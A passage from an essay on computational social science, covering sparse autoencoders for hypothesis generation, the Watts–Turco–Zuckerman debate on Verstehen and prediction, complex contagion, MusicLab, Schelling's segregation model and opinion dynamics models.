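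### Turning a model's features into hypotheses

Computational researchers have also responded by building tools that describe a model's features in words. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few features from a long list. An encoder turns the embedding x into a list of numbers, z, in which all but a few must be zero, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, called x̂. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. Any one text touches on only a few of the many things people write about, so limiting the number of active features tends to produce features that each match one recognisable idea.

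*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used this method to find what distinguishes Republican from Democratic speeches in the US Congress of 2005 to 2007. The autoencoder had 4,096 features, of which 32 could be active in any one text. A regression picked the 20 features that best predicted the speaker's party. For each feature, a language model read ten texts in which it was strongly active and ten in which it was weakly active, and described the difference in a phrase. Another model then marked which of the held-back speeches fitted each phrase, so that the researchers could test whether the phrase still predicted party.

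They did the same for restaurant reviews and news headlines. Of the 60 resulting hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three rival methods. Many of the hypotheses are also easier to understand than word counts. An earlier study had found that "oil companies" was a Democratic phrase, which does not show what Democrats thought of the companies. The corresponding hypothesis from the autoencoder was that the speaker criticises oil companies or the industry's practices.

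A plausible label for a feature can still be wrong. The language model described one feature of the restaurant reviews as disputes over billing or refunds, and on another attempt as management's efforts to deal with a complaint. The billing label fitted the feature better and accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in ratings, while the other accounted for almost none. Movva and colleagues therefore generate three labels for each feature and keep the one that best matches the texts.

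The paper also reports how much predictive accuracy is lost at each step from embedding to phrase, which roughly shows how much of the mismatch the tool removes. For the speeches, putting the 20 features into words did not reduce accuracy, and the only loss came from using 20 features instead of all 4,096. For the reviews, putting the features into words lowered R-squared by 0.06, to 0.76. For the headlines, the largest loss came at the first step, when the autoencoder replaced the embeddings. On these tasks, then, the readable phrases keep most of the selected features' predictive accuracy.

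The list of features is less dependable than the individual phrases. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose report in a 2025 paper of that title, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). The same thing happened with Burrell's digit recogniser. This matters less here because, as Peng and colleagues point out, a researcher who has a phrase can test it directly on the texts without the autoencoder. They recommend autoencoders for discovering ideas nobody had thought of, but concede that simpler methods have done better at detecting ideas researchers can already name. They also hope autoencoders will expose spurious correlations, but Kantamneni (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful*, got similar results on that task with simple methods.

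These phrases describe patterns in texts but do not explain how a large language model reached a particular answer. Anthropic has developed natural language autoencoders for that purpose. One copy of a model turns an internal state into English, another turns the English back into a state, and training rewards a close match with the original. In three models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the states. But Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can identify a state without correctly describing what it does, as a shelf number identifies a book without describing its contents. Anthropic advises reading the output for general themes and checks its findings by other methods.

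A feature that can be put into words may still predict a category for incidental reasons. In Movva and colleagues' results, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the strongest sign of a Republican. Speeches that contained it were 30 percentage points more likely to be Republican. But the phrase is a procedural formula, and Republicans ran the schedule because they then had a majority in both houses. After the Democrats took over in 2007, it may well have become a sign of a Democrat. The hypothesis is easy to read and true of the data, but it isn't evidence of what Republicans believe.

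Xu and colleagues try to prevent such results by comparing speeches within groups that the researcher chooses, much as one would compare Republicans and Democrats from the same park states. For Congress, they separated policy debate from procedure. They also used transcripts of mathematics lessons to study what distinguishes teachers who are good at helping pupils with mistakes, and grouped these lessons by how much the teacher had to manage behaviour. With the older method, teachers' language for enforcing compliance had seemed relevant, while the new method pointed to prompting pupils to explain concepts to one another.

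Experts rated the hypotheses that only the new method found at an average of 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.50 for those that only the older method found. This evidence is weak because each average covers only five hypotheses and each dataset had two raters. Procedural talk also remained prominent in the results for Congress. The method cannot discover which groups to compare, so the researcher has to know beforehand that asking for unanimous consent is a procedural request and not a political opinion.

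## Whether an explanation must make sense of people's reasons

Understanding what people are doing helps researchers avoid some mistakes, such as treating a request for unanimous consent as a political opinion. It can also make a wrong explanation more convincing, as when psychologists found it natural that Americans had grown angrier throughout 11 September. In the *American Journal of Sociology*, sociologists debated how far to trust explanations based on people's reasons. Duncan Watts, then at Microsoft Research, began the debate with *Common sense and sociological explanations* (2014). Catherine Turco and Ezra Zuckerman, of MIT's Sloan School of Management, answered in *Verstehen for Sociology* (2017), and Watts replied the same year.

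Watts thinks sociologists often accept an explanation because it makes sense and then treat it as causal. Turco and Zuckerman think working out people's reasons usually leads to better causal explanations.

### Watts's case

When a stranger does something odd, we explain it by imagining what would have led us to do the same in his position. Watts argues that sociologists do much the same, whatever theory they profess. One of his examples is a study of American schoolteachers who altered their pupils' answers on standardised tests. The data showed the cheating, but to make sense of it a researcher has to imagine what a teacher stood to gain, how likely she thought she was to be caught, and whether low pay had weakened her scruples.

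Watts wants explanations from which we can work out what would have happened if things had been different, a standard he takes from the philosopher James Woodward. An account of the teacher's motives might meet that standard. But being able to imagine cheating in her place does not show that higher pay would have kept her honest.

He thinks the history of rational choice theory shows how easily theorists can lower the standard. The theory's early supporters drew sharp predictions from the assumption that people pursue fixed goals efficiently. When critics produced evidence against this assumption, supporters widened it to allow for generosity, limited knowledge and, in some versions, habit. The theory could then make sense of a much wider range of behaviour, but it predicted less.

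Watts describes three problems with inferring causes from what makes sense. The frame problem is that nobody can list in advance which details of a situation will matter. When we imagine a situation, we fill in details without noticing, and we may fill in the wrong ones. In one experiment, shoppers bought more German wine when the shop played German music, but few people imagining that choice would think of the music. In everyday life, quick feedback corrects most such errors. A diner whose waiter greets him in a Slavic language may wonder whether the waiter is a spy, but once the diner answers in English, he will soon learn that the waiter mistook him for someone else. Sociologists don't get this feedback when they explain a distant revolution.

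The indeterminacy problem arises when people respond to one another. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he will join in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, the person with threshold 2 joins them, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join a single rioter, so the riot would end with one participant.

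The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A reporter who saw the two crowds would probably describe one as furious and the other as orderly with a single troublemaker, and would look for the cause in the crowds' moods. Very different crowds can also act the same way, since 100 people with thresholds of 0 would all riot too. We can therefore infer little from the outcome about what the people in a crowd wanted.

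Watts's outcome problem is that an event's importance depends on what happens later. A historian can describe the creation of HTML, the language of web pages, as the invention of the World Wide Web only because browsers, search engines and online shops later made the Web important. Nobody could have described it that way at the time. An explanation of how someone came to "invent the Web" therefore relies on knowledge that the people involved did not have, and a later event may change what needs explaining.

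In his 2017 reply, Watts illustrated the appeal of such explanations with the success of the Beatles. He imagined his colleagues at Microsoft collecting data on every band ever formed and training a model to predict sales. They would probably get an R-squared of 0.3 to 0.4 and find that the best predictor was having a single star, usually the lead singer. The Beatles had no single star, so the model would leave their success unexplained. A cultural historian could point to the band's unusual background in Liverpool skiffle groups, American baby boomers coming of age with money to spend, and the country's need for cheering up after President Kennedy's assassination. This explanation is far more satisfying, but we can't rerun the 1960s without the assassination and see how many records the band sells. The historian has many possible causes and one outcome, and can test the explanation only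 by imagining the alternative.

Watts concluded that such an explanation cannot be causal, which is too strong. Nobody can observe how a single case would have turned out without the supposed cause. This is true even of a patient in a drug trial, yet we can have good reason to think that the drug cured him if it cured many similar patients. The historian's difficulty is a lack of comparable cases. Watts's own remedy relies on such cases. The researcher builds an explanation from some of them, uses it to predict another that played no part in forming it, and checks the result. Someone who thinks that national grief helped the Beatles could check whether cheerful foreign bands have done unusually well in other grieving countries.

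This is an out-of-sample test in a broad sense, since the new case can lie in the past, and the prediction can be a probability and can concern a general pattern rather than a particular event. Watts accepts that passing the test does not establish a cause, because a correlation can also predict well. He also expects testing to make explanations less satisfying. A 2010 study by Brand and Xie found that the people least likely to go to college gained the most in earnings from going. The pattern was strong for men in a national survey and for women in a Wisconsin survey, but close to zero for the other two groups. The results support the weaker conclusion that there is little evidence that the people most likely to go to college gain the most.

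### The case for working out people's reasons

Turco and Zuckerman accept that a causal explanation has to make predictions in this broad sense. They object that Watts shows only that Verstehen is not sufficient for a valid explanation. It may still help, and he does not show that researchers who ignore people's reasons avoid the problems he describes. They think overfitting, or mistaking accidents in the data for a general pattern, is a greater danger when nobody has any idea why a pattern should hold. An explanation in terms of reasons has to both fit the data and describe something a reasonable person might do.

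Turco and Zuckerman's best example comes from experiments in social psychology. Researchers divided people into groups on arbitrary grounds, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and found that participants favoured members of their own group. Psychologists generally took this as a basic human tendency. The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues instead considered how the situation looked to participants. The groups were almost all that participants knew about each other, so they could reasonably guess that others would cooperate along those lines and worry about their own reputation in the group. Yamagishi predicted that the favouritism would disappear if participants knew their own group but also knew that the others had not been told it. Turco and Zuckerman report that an experiment confirmed this. Considering people's reasons had led to a prediction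 that the older account had not made.

Turco and Zuckerman also defend ethnography, which Watts had not mentioned. Harel Shapira spent time between 2005 and 2008 with the Minutemen, American volunteers who patrolled the Mexican border. The volunteers talked about immigration and terrorism, but they rarely saw a migrant, and Shapira came to think, "We aren't here to catch Mexicans." Most were veterans who missed military life, and the patrols gave them uniforms, call signs and a chain of command. Turco and Zuckerman predict from this that movements will recruit veterans more successfully if their activities resemble soldiering. The idea is sensible, and researchers would not easily have got it from a survey. But Turco and Zuckerman do not report testing it, and Watts says plausible explanations tend to stop at this stage.

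Ethnography partly answers the frame problem, which is mainly an objection to imagining other people's situations. An ethnographer in the shop does not have to imagine the music. But she could still miss its effect, because shoppers who are unaware of the effect will not mention it when she asks about the wine.

### Small worlds and ideas that need confirmation

Turco and Zuckerman then turn to Watts's own research. In 1998, he and the mathematician Steven Strogatz showed how a "small world" can arise. If most people's ties are to others nearby, a few shortcuts between distant parts of the network are enough to connect everyone in a few steps. A disease can then spread quickly. Turco and Zuckerman point out that information and customs may not, because people, unlike the nodes in a model of disease, may want something in return for passing on valuable information. People may also hesitate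 to act on what they hear from only one contact.

Damon Centola and Michael Macy developed the point about hesitation in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007). A simple contagion, such as measles, can spread through a single contact, while a complex contagion requires contact with several people who have already adopted the behaviour. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2017) give several reasons for this in *Complex Contagions*. A fax machine is of little use to someone until several of their contacts have one, and doctors have avoided new treatments until they saw several colleagues use them.

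A small example shows why a shortcut can fail. Ten people, numbered 1 to 10, stand in a circle, and each knows the two nearest people on either side. Persons 1 and 2 adopt a new practice, and everyone else will adopt it once two of their contacts have. Persons 3 and 10 each know both 1 and 2, so they adopt in the first round. In the second round, 4 adopts because 2 and 3 have, and 9 adopts because 10 and 1 have. After four rounds, everyone has adopted.

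Suppose a long tie between 2 and 7 replaces the tie between 2 and 4. If one contact were enough, 7 would adopt at once. But 7 knows only one adopter and waits, while 4, no longer tied to 2, also knows only one adopter, 3. The practice stops on that side and has to travel round the other way, which takes five rounds instead of four. If we also replace the tie between 1 and 9 with one between 1 and 6, the practice stops for good after the first round, when the adopters are 1, 2, 3 and 10. Each of the other six people needs to know two adopters but knows only one: 4 and 5 know 3, 6 knows 1, 7 knows 2, and 8 and 9 know 10.

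Guilbeault and colleagues describe field evidence that this matters. A trial in 200 villages in Malawi introduced pit planting, a technique that can raise maize yields in dry areas. Researchers chose which farmers to train by using a model of complex contagion in some villages and local knowledge in others. After three years, the technique had not spread at all in 45 per cent of the villages where they relied on local knowledge. Villages where they used the model were 56 per cent more likely to take it up.

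Later work complicates this success for Verstehen. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) changed one assumption by allowing people to adopt occasionally after contact with a single adopter, as field studies suggest they do. In the ring above, if any one of the six people waiting does this, all the others will follow. In simulations of 1,000 people, the behaviour spread faster in networks with long ties than in purely local ones once the chance of adopting from a single contact was above 0.74 per cent per round. Adding random long ties also sped up the spread in simulations on hundreds of real social networks.

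By thinking about people's reasons, researchers correctly inferred that people may want confirmation before they act. But they could not learn from those reasons how often people act without it, and the effect of long ties depends on how often they do.

### MusicLab

The other study they criticise is MusicLab, an experiment that Watts ran with Matthew Salganik and Peter Dodds. According to *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009), more than 14,000 people took part. They could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each one. *Of Songs and Men* explains that the researchers assigned this second group to separate "worlds", eight for each of two strengths of social influence, and that download counts started the same in every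 world and then accumulated separately. If quality decided success, the same songs should have been the most downloaded in every world.

In the MusicLab experiment, seeing other people's choices made the hits bigger and harder to predict, and both effects were larger when the influence was stronger. A song that happened to get a few early downloads looked better to the next listener, who was then more likely to download it. MusicLab is a good example of the kind of prediction Watts recommends, because its designers predicted the pattern of success without claiming to know which songs would succeed.

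Turco and Zuckerman accept the result but question how far it extends. Participants in MusicLab were anonymous, so a listener had no reason to avoid a popular song for fear of seeming unoriginal, and an early lead could only grow. Outside the laboratory, popularity can put people off. Parents may like a first name until they meet several children who have it, and fashions in names and clothes come and go partly for this reason. Under an authoritarian government, where unusual tastes might look disloyal, people might have reason to follow the crowd even if they disliked what was popular.

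This argument about scope is convincing, but Turco and Zuckerman offer no experiment to support it. A direct test would compare anonymous listeners with listeners whose friends can see their choices, and check whether the most popular songs start to become less popular. The original finding also needs careful interpretation, because MusicLab did not fully separate the effect of download counts from the effect of a song's position on the page. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) notes this problem. In one later experiment, position had twice as much effect as social influence, and another experiment found no evidence of social influence. Asking participants what they wanted would not have revealed the problem, because it concerns what they saw first.

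### Watts's reply

Watts thought that Turco and Zuckerman had misread him, but admitted that he had made it easy. He had written that sociologists who want causal explanations must place less emphasis on whether those explanations make sense, and he now said that he should have added "when evaluating them". A researcher can get an explanation from ethnography, mathematics, data mining or just sitting and thinking, and Verstehen plays some part in all of these. He objected to treating the fact that an explanation makes sense as evidence that it is true.

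He added that his small-world model had begun with Verstehen. When he moved from Australia to Cornell for graduate school, he noticed that he had become a link between two groups of friends who would otherwise have been far apart, which gave him the idea of a shortcut. But he could not work out by introspection how the number of steps between people would change as the network grew, and needed mathematics for that.

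Watts then criticized one of Turco and Zuckerman's examples of useful Verstehen. They had compared Granovetter's thresholds with a similar model by the sociologist Stanley Lieberson, in which people join once enough others have but lose interest when too many have. To choose between the models, they said, we should put ourselves in the position of the people concerned. If people are contributing to a public good, such as a protest that could benefit everyone, popularity will not deter them and Granovetter's model applies. If they are choosing music or names, they may want to stand out, so Lieberson's model fits better.

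In 2008, however, Watts and Dunia López-Pintado had shown mathematically that popularity can attract people, deter them, or do first one and then the other, in both kinds of situation. Suppose it takes ten volunteers to clean a beach. If only two have signed up, a third may think the effort hopeless. If eight have, a ninth may feel his help will make the difference. Once ten have, an eleventh has a good reason to stay at home, although everyone will enjoy the clean beach. Turco and Zuckerman were right that the benefit of a public good need not fall as more people contribute, but they overlooked that the value of an additional contribution can fall.

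The mathematics shows that their rule has exceptions, but not how common they are. Watts said that nobody had yet answered the empirical question of which model fits which setting. Researchers could start to answer it by asking people why they stayed away from the beach. His example is therefore a much stronger argument against settling the question by imagination than against using interviews.

### What still divides them

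By the end, the two sides agreed on several points. Watts accepted that sociologists need Verstehen, that ethnography is as capable as other methods of producing insight, and that if two explanations have passed the same tests, researchers should prefer the one that makes more sense. Turco and Zuckerman accepted that an explanation can make sense and still be wrong. They also conceded that explanations based on reasons will always fall short of what sociologists might hope for, partly because so much depends on context and partly because of reflexivity. Turco and Zuckerman disagreed with each other about whether ethnographers should have to write down explicit predictions.

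The remaining disagreement is partly about the future. Watts predicts that fewer satisfying explanations will survive as sociologists test them on more data, and that sociologists will have to choose between storytelling and science. Turco and Zuckerman hold that understanding people's reasons often, and perhaps always, improves prediction. The evidence from predicting individual lives partly supports each side. Asking people about their plans helped to predict births, but interviewing families in the Fragile Families study did not reveal an easy way to improve the predictions.

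Both sides also judge Verstehen by what it adds to causal explanation. Winch would have thought that Turco and Zuckerman conceded too much by accepting this standard. Researchers who run an out-of-sample test of who joins a protest, for instance, assume that they already know what the protesters count as joining.

### Combining prediction and explanation

Watts has since looked for ways to avoid the choice he predicted. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, argued that researchers should treat predictive accuracy and interpretability as complements when they evaluate an explanation. In 2021, Jake Hofman, Watts and others published a fuller proposal in *Nature*, "Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science". The Computational Social Science Lab, which Watts directs at the University of Pennsylvania, describes it as a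 scheme with two dimensions. One is whether a study aims to explain or to predict, and the other is whether it concerns the world as it is or the effects of changing it. Research on school tutoring could fall into any of the four categories:

| | Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **No change to the situation** | Describe how grades differ between schools | Forecast which pupils will have low grades next year |
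| **A change to the situation** | Estimate how tutoring affected grades in schools that tried it | Predict how tutoring will affect grades in a school that has not tried it |

Hofman and his co-authors call the work in the bottom right-hand box integrative modelling, and say it is rare. It is close to what Watts asked for in 2014, because the researcher has to use a causal relationship to predict a case that has not yet occurred. They want more such studies, labels stating which box a study belongs to and how detailed its claims are, and open-science practices such as registering a predictive analysis in advance.

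The scheme would have helped in some of the disputes described earlier. A label on Google Flu Trends would have made clear that it forecast influenza under existing conditions and was not designed to predict what would happen if the search engine changed. But the scheme does more to reconcile prediction with causal analysis than to reconcile either with interpretation, because neither of its dimensions concerns what an action means to the people involved. "Explanation" here covers describing patterns and estimating effects, so a researcher could fill every box without asking a pupil what she thought the tutoring was for.

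Other researchers have recently called for similar labels. *Modeling Social Systems* (2025) argues that models are useful when it is clear whether they are meant to explore, explain or predict. *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for that field, asks researchers to state whether a claim is a description, a forecast, a causal effect or something else. This request came five years after the *Nature* article, which suggests that such labels are not yet routine.

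*ExAtlas* (2026) comes closer to integrative modelling. The system holds out one social science experiment at a time and predicts its effect from the others, if it classifies them as suitable. This resembles Watts's procedure, but a successful prediction would not necessarily explain the effect. One of the paper's baselines averages the results of the nine most similar experiments. Such an average could predict an intervention's effect well without showing what causes it.

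Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, cites the 2021 proposal among the reasons for social scientists' growing interest in prediction, and works out what a study needs in order to predict well. Her results also reveal a difficulty with Watts's test. Suppose that researchers fit an ordinary regression with p predictors to n people, and test it by leaving out each person in turn. If no small group of people differs greatly from the rest on the predictors, the model can be expected to match or beat guessing the average only if the predictors account for at least this share of the variation in the population:

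minimum R² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × (p + 1)/n

With 100 people and ten predictors, the minimum is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.11, or about 0.12. It can rise to about 0.19 if the predictors overlap and a few people have extreme values. An explanation that truly accounts for 10 per cent of the variation would be expected to fail in such a study, with an R-squared of about −0.02. With 1,000 people and evenly spread data, it would score about 0.09. Tipton applied her formulas to a published study that predicted personality from smartphone use. She found that ordinary regression could not have been expected to beat the average, but ridge regression, which limits the size of the coefficients, could.

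A failed out-of-sample test may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or only that the study was too small. Researchers can use Tipton's formulas to check whether a study is large enough before they collect the outcomes. A historian studying the Beatles has only a handful of comparable bands, so the test would rarely distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

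## Modelling society as a system of simple agents

In an agent-based model, many artificial individuals follow rules, and their interactions produce a collective pattern. A modeller can run this artificial society thousands of times and change one thing at a time, which a historian cannot do with a real one. Because the modeller wrote the rules, she knows exactly why each individual acted, but it is much harder to establish whether real people act for similar reasons. Critics also see such models as a revival of social physics, the attempt to find general laws of society like those of physics.

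### From Comte to the physics of cities

The French philosopher Auguste Comte set out his plan for a social physics in a series of volumes between 1830 and 1842. He believed that social life followed invariable laws. For him, a law stated exactly which events resemble or follow one another. He was not looking for causes, as Pardo-Guerra (2026) explains in *Machine Demons*.

In 1835, the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet published a social physics of his own. He had noticed that a population's numbers of crimes and suicides hardly changed from year to year, although each act looked like an individual's free decision, and he found this regularity terrifying. He summarised populations by their "average man" and held that society prepares crimes and the criminal merely carries them out. Comte was annoyed at losing the name and coined another, *sociologie*. He did not object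 to observing regularities, but he thought that a collection of them was not yet a science without a theory of how societies hold together and develop.

Pardo-Guerra argues that machine learning does what Comte disliked in Quetelet's work, finding stable patterns without a theory to organise them. Researchers then describe these patterns in causal language. A model that predicts incarceration rates from neighbourhood characteristics, for example, shows where rates are high but not what makes them high.

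*Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* (Törnberg and Uitermark, 2026) names two modern heirs of Comte. The physicist Geoffrey West looks for mathematical laws that cities share with living organisms. Alex Pentland, who co-wrote computational social science's founding article, asks how large datasets could help to "engineer" society for more innovation and cooperation. The manifesto *Social Physics*, written by 22 researchers, is less ambitious. It rejects the search for immutable laws and calls for regularities with stated limits.

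### Schelling's model of segregation

The most famous agent-based model can be run without a computer. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1971) asked what would happen if people of two kinds did not mind living together but did not want to be too heavily outnumbered. He worked out the answer by hand and told readers how to repeat the exercise with a roll of pennies and a roll of nickels.

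A line of ten agents, five Xs and five Os, is enough to show how such a model works. Each agent's neighbours are the two nearest agents on each side, or fewer at the ends. An agent is content if at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind. The discontented agents take turns from left to right, and each moves to the nearest place where it would be content, squeezing in between two others if necessary.

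| | The line |
|---|---|
| Start | X X O X O X O O X O |
| After one move | X X X O O X O O X O |
| After two moves | X X X X O O O O X O |
| After three moves | X X X X X O O O O O |

At the start, three agents are discontented. The O in third place has only one O among its four neighbours, so it moves two places to the right, where it has two. The X in sixth place now has four Os around it and moves two places to the left to join the other Xs. The X in ninth place also has only Os for neighbours and has to move past four of them. All the agents are then content, and the two kinds are completely separate. The share of neighbours of an agent's own kind has doubled from 41 to 82 per cent, though no agent wanted more than 50.

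Schelling's own line had 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order, and each agent counted the four nearest on either side as its neighbours. Twenty-six agents were discontented at first. After two rounds of moves, the line consisted of six solid blocks, and 81.5 per cent of neighbours were alike. Thirty of the 70 agents had no neighbour of the other kind. Yet a line that alternated between stars and zeros would have satisfied every agent except some near the ends. Schelling found the same tendency on a board of 208 squares, where agents moved to empty squares. In one run, the share of like neighbours rose from about half to about four fifths.

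*Emergence* (2025), a physicist's review of several sciences, reports that agents who want only 30 per cent of their neighbours to be like themselves will still separate. How far they separate is harder to determine. *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues, 2012) studies a very large ring of agents who want half of their neighbours to be like themselves, and where two agents swap places when both are unhappy. If agents consider *w* neighbours on each side, a block of *w* + 1 agents of one kind can never break up, because even those at its edges have *w* like neighbours out of 2*w*. In the ten-agent line, where *w* is 2, the three Xs on the left after the first move form such a block.

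Blocks of both kinds appear all around the ring and stop each other from growing. Brandt and colleagues proved that the average length of a single-kind stretch therefore depends on the size of a neighbourhood, not the size of the society. They call the result "nearly integrated". On a two-dimensional grid, single-kind regions can be much larger. *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (2015) proves that their size grows exponentially with the area of a neighbourhood when agents demand slightly less than half. Mild preferences can thus produce separation in many versions of the model, but small tabletop experiments are a poor guide to how much separation a large city would have.

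### What the model explains

Schelling's model shows that people can end up living apart without having wanted to, but it is not evidence that people who live apart didn't want to. *Emergence* correctly states that segregation "does not necessarily imply racism", but agents who refused to have any neighbour of the other kind would separate too. As with Granovetter's crowds, the outcome alone does not show what people wanted. *Schelling segregation dynamics in densely-connected social network graphs* (2025) reports that Nigel Gilbert showed in 2002 that many different models produce patterns like those of real cities. A realistic pattern is therefore weak evidence for any one model.

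Schelling acknowledged that his model left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and that his own subject might rank third in importance. The notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model "extremely beautiful" but says that it has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in America. The reason, according to Törnberg and Uitermark, is that the model starts with two groups and their preferences, which a study of real segregation has to explain. Such a study would need to examine how people came to see one another as black or white, and how zoning, violence and unequal wealth affected their choices.

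Törnberg and Uitermark go too far when they say that treating segregation as an emergent pattern "negates the possibility of political action". Schelling pointed out that economic differences might first separate people and make them conscious of colour, and that their own choices could then keep them apart. Closing the income gap might then fail to undo the segregation. This is useful to anyone who wants an integrated city, because it suggests that a policy may have to do more than remove the original cause.

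Researchers have also replaced Schelling's assumed preferences with real ones, and the results depend on details that he could ignore. William Clark found in 1991 that preferences taken from American surveys did not match Schelling's rule but still generated segregation. The sociologists Bruch and Mare disagreed in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*. In their simulations, high segregation appeared only if people had a sharp threshold for a neighbourhood's racial make-up and were indifferent to changes above or below it. People's responses to descriptions of imaginary neighbourhoods changed gradually with the neighbourhoods' racial make-up, so Bruch and Mare concluded that racial preferences alone might not explain the segregation of real cities.

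Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, repeated Bruch and Mare's simulations and reported that the results for gradual preferences were wrong. In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare agreed that gradual preferences can produce segregation if people's choices depend strongly enough on them and little enough on chance. Answering the question therefore depends partly on measuring how much their neighbours' race matters to families who also care about rent, schools and the journey to work.

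People who play the game behave somewhat differently from Schelling's agents. *Using Gamified Experiments to Tame Complexity* (2025) compares real players with 10,000 simulations from each starting board. The simulations ended with average segregation scores of 0.86 to 0.89, and the players' scores were significantly lower on every board. Other researchers are trying to make the agents more lifelike. *SocioVerse2* (2026), for example, uses a language model to generate the decisions of simulated Chicago households.

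### Models of opinion

Models of opinion use the same approach to study how people come to agree or split into camps. A well-known one is the Hegselmann–Krause model, in which people listen only to those who already think roughly as they do. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) calls the largest difference they will tolerate the confidence bound, ε. Each person *i* has an opinion *x* between 0 and 1, and in each round replaces it with the average opinion of everyone within the bound, including themselves:

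xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 / |Nᵢ|) Σ xⱼ(t), summed over everyone j in Nᵢ

Here Nᵢ is the group of people whose opinions differ from person *i*'s by no more than ε, the tolerance, and |Nᵢ| is the size of that group. Suppose four people have opinions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. If ε is 0.25, each listens to only one other person. The first two settle at 0.2 and the other two at 0.8, and their opinions never change again. If ε is 0.5, the two people in the middle also listen to each other. The opinions are 0.20, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.80 after one round, and 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 after two. After three rounds, all four people agree at 0.5.

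Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, checked whether opinions in Europe change in this way. They took the Hegselmann–Krause model, another simple model by Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, and two more realistic ones, of which one came from experiments. They fitted each model to early rounds of the European Social Survey and used it to predict later rounds from the ones just before. To give the models something to predict, they chose six questions on which answers had changed a good deal, such as attitudes to immigration in Britain and trust in other people in Hungary. Their score resembles R-squared, but its zero point is a prediction of no change instead of the average:

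V = 1 − E / E₀

where E is the total distance between the predicted and actual distributions of opinion, and E₀ is the same distance for someone who predicts no change at all.

All four models scored around zero, and none consistently beat the prediction of no change. The fitting procedure tended to choose settings under which the agents' opinions hardly changed. For instance, it could set the confidence bound close to zero, so that agents ignored one another's opinions. The procedure seems sound, because when Moor-Smith and Carpentras gave it artificial data from the two simple models or the experimental one, it found settings that reproduced the data well.

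In the Deffuant model, two people meet and, if their opinions are close enough, each moves the same distance towards the other. People at 0.2 and 0.4 might move to 0.25 and 0.35, but their average is still 0.3. The average opinion of the whole population can therefore never change, so the model cannot reproduce a country as a whole becoming friendlier to immigrants, whatever its settings. An interviewer could ask people what had changed their minds, and some would presumably mention things the model leaves out, such as an election or a new neighbour.

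The test has limits. The survey interviews different people in each round, so it shows how the distribution of opinion changed but not who influenced whom. Moor-Smith and Carpentras also acknowledge that their score penalizes models with a large random element, and that four models cannot represent the whole field. Still, researchers have proposed using models like these to guide policy on vaccination and climate change, and these four are not ready for that use.

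### Two meanings of complexity

Modellers and anthropologists both call society complex, but Törnberg and Uitermark argue that they mean different things. In *systems complexity*, the parts are simple and the complexity comes from their interactions. Ants build an anthill although no single ant has a plan of it, and the agents in Schelling's line sort themselves into solid blocks although none of them wants that result. A modeller hopes to find a few rules that generate the pattern. In *anthropological complexity*, the parts are themselves hard to understand, because people's actions have several meanings that overlap and change. An anthropologist distrusts a simple rule because it may hide what she most wants to describe, such as the difference between a wink and a parody of a wink.

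Törnberg and Uitermark suggest that asking someone whether science should simplify or complicate shows which side they are on. They admit that the division is schematic, and many researchers would give different answers for different questions. But it does help identify what Schelling's agents lack. They can detect whether their neighbours are stars or zeros but have no way to represent what it means to be a star.

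Törnberg and Törnberg (2018), in *The limits of computation*, argue that digital data encourage researchers to see society only as a pattern that emerges from many small interactions, because platform records show who replied to whom. The records do not show the platform's design or the interests behind it. Törnberg and Törnberg compare this to watching people play a game without seeing the rules or who made them.

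Their best example is the retweet. Twitter users began to copy and credit one another's messages as an informal habit, the company then built a button for it, and the button helped produce the cascades that researchers call viral. Someone who saw only the cascades might think they reflected a natural law of how ideas spread. Modellers can partly answer this objection by including the platform's rules in their models, and *Social Physics* recommends treating recommendation algorithms as part of the mechanism. This is easier for a company's engineers than for outsiders, who often don't know the rules.

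### Laws that people can read

Törnberg and Uitermark's deeper argument rests on reflexivity. Unlike particles, people may act differently after reading research about themselves or hearing what their doctors and employers have read.

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect. Someone who receives a new diagnosis may start to understand and describe herself in its terms, so the next doctor to study the condition meets a somewhat different patient. Pardo-Guerra contrasts this with mass, which stays the same however often physicists discuss it. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens called a similar loop between social science and society a double hermeneutic, which Blakely took up in his double-H effect. Törnberg and Uitermark conclude that there can be "no social laws in the strong sense" because people can notice any regularity and undo it.

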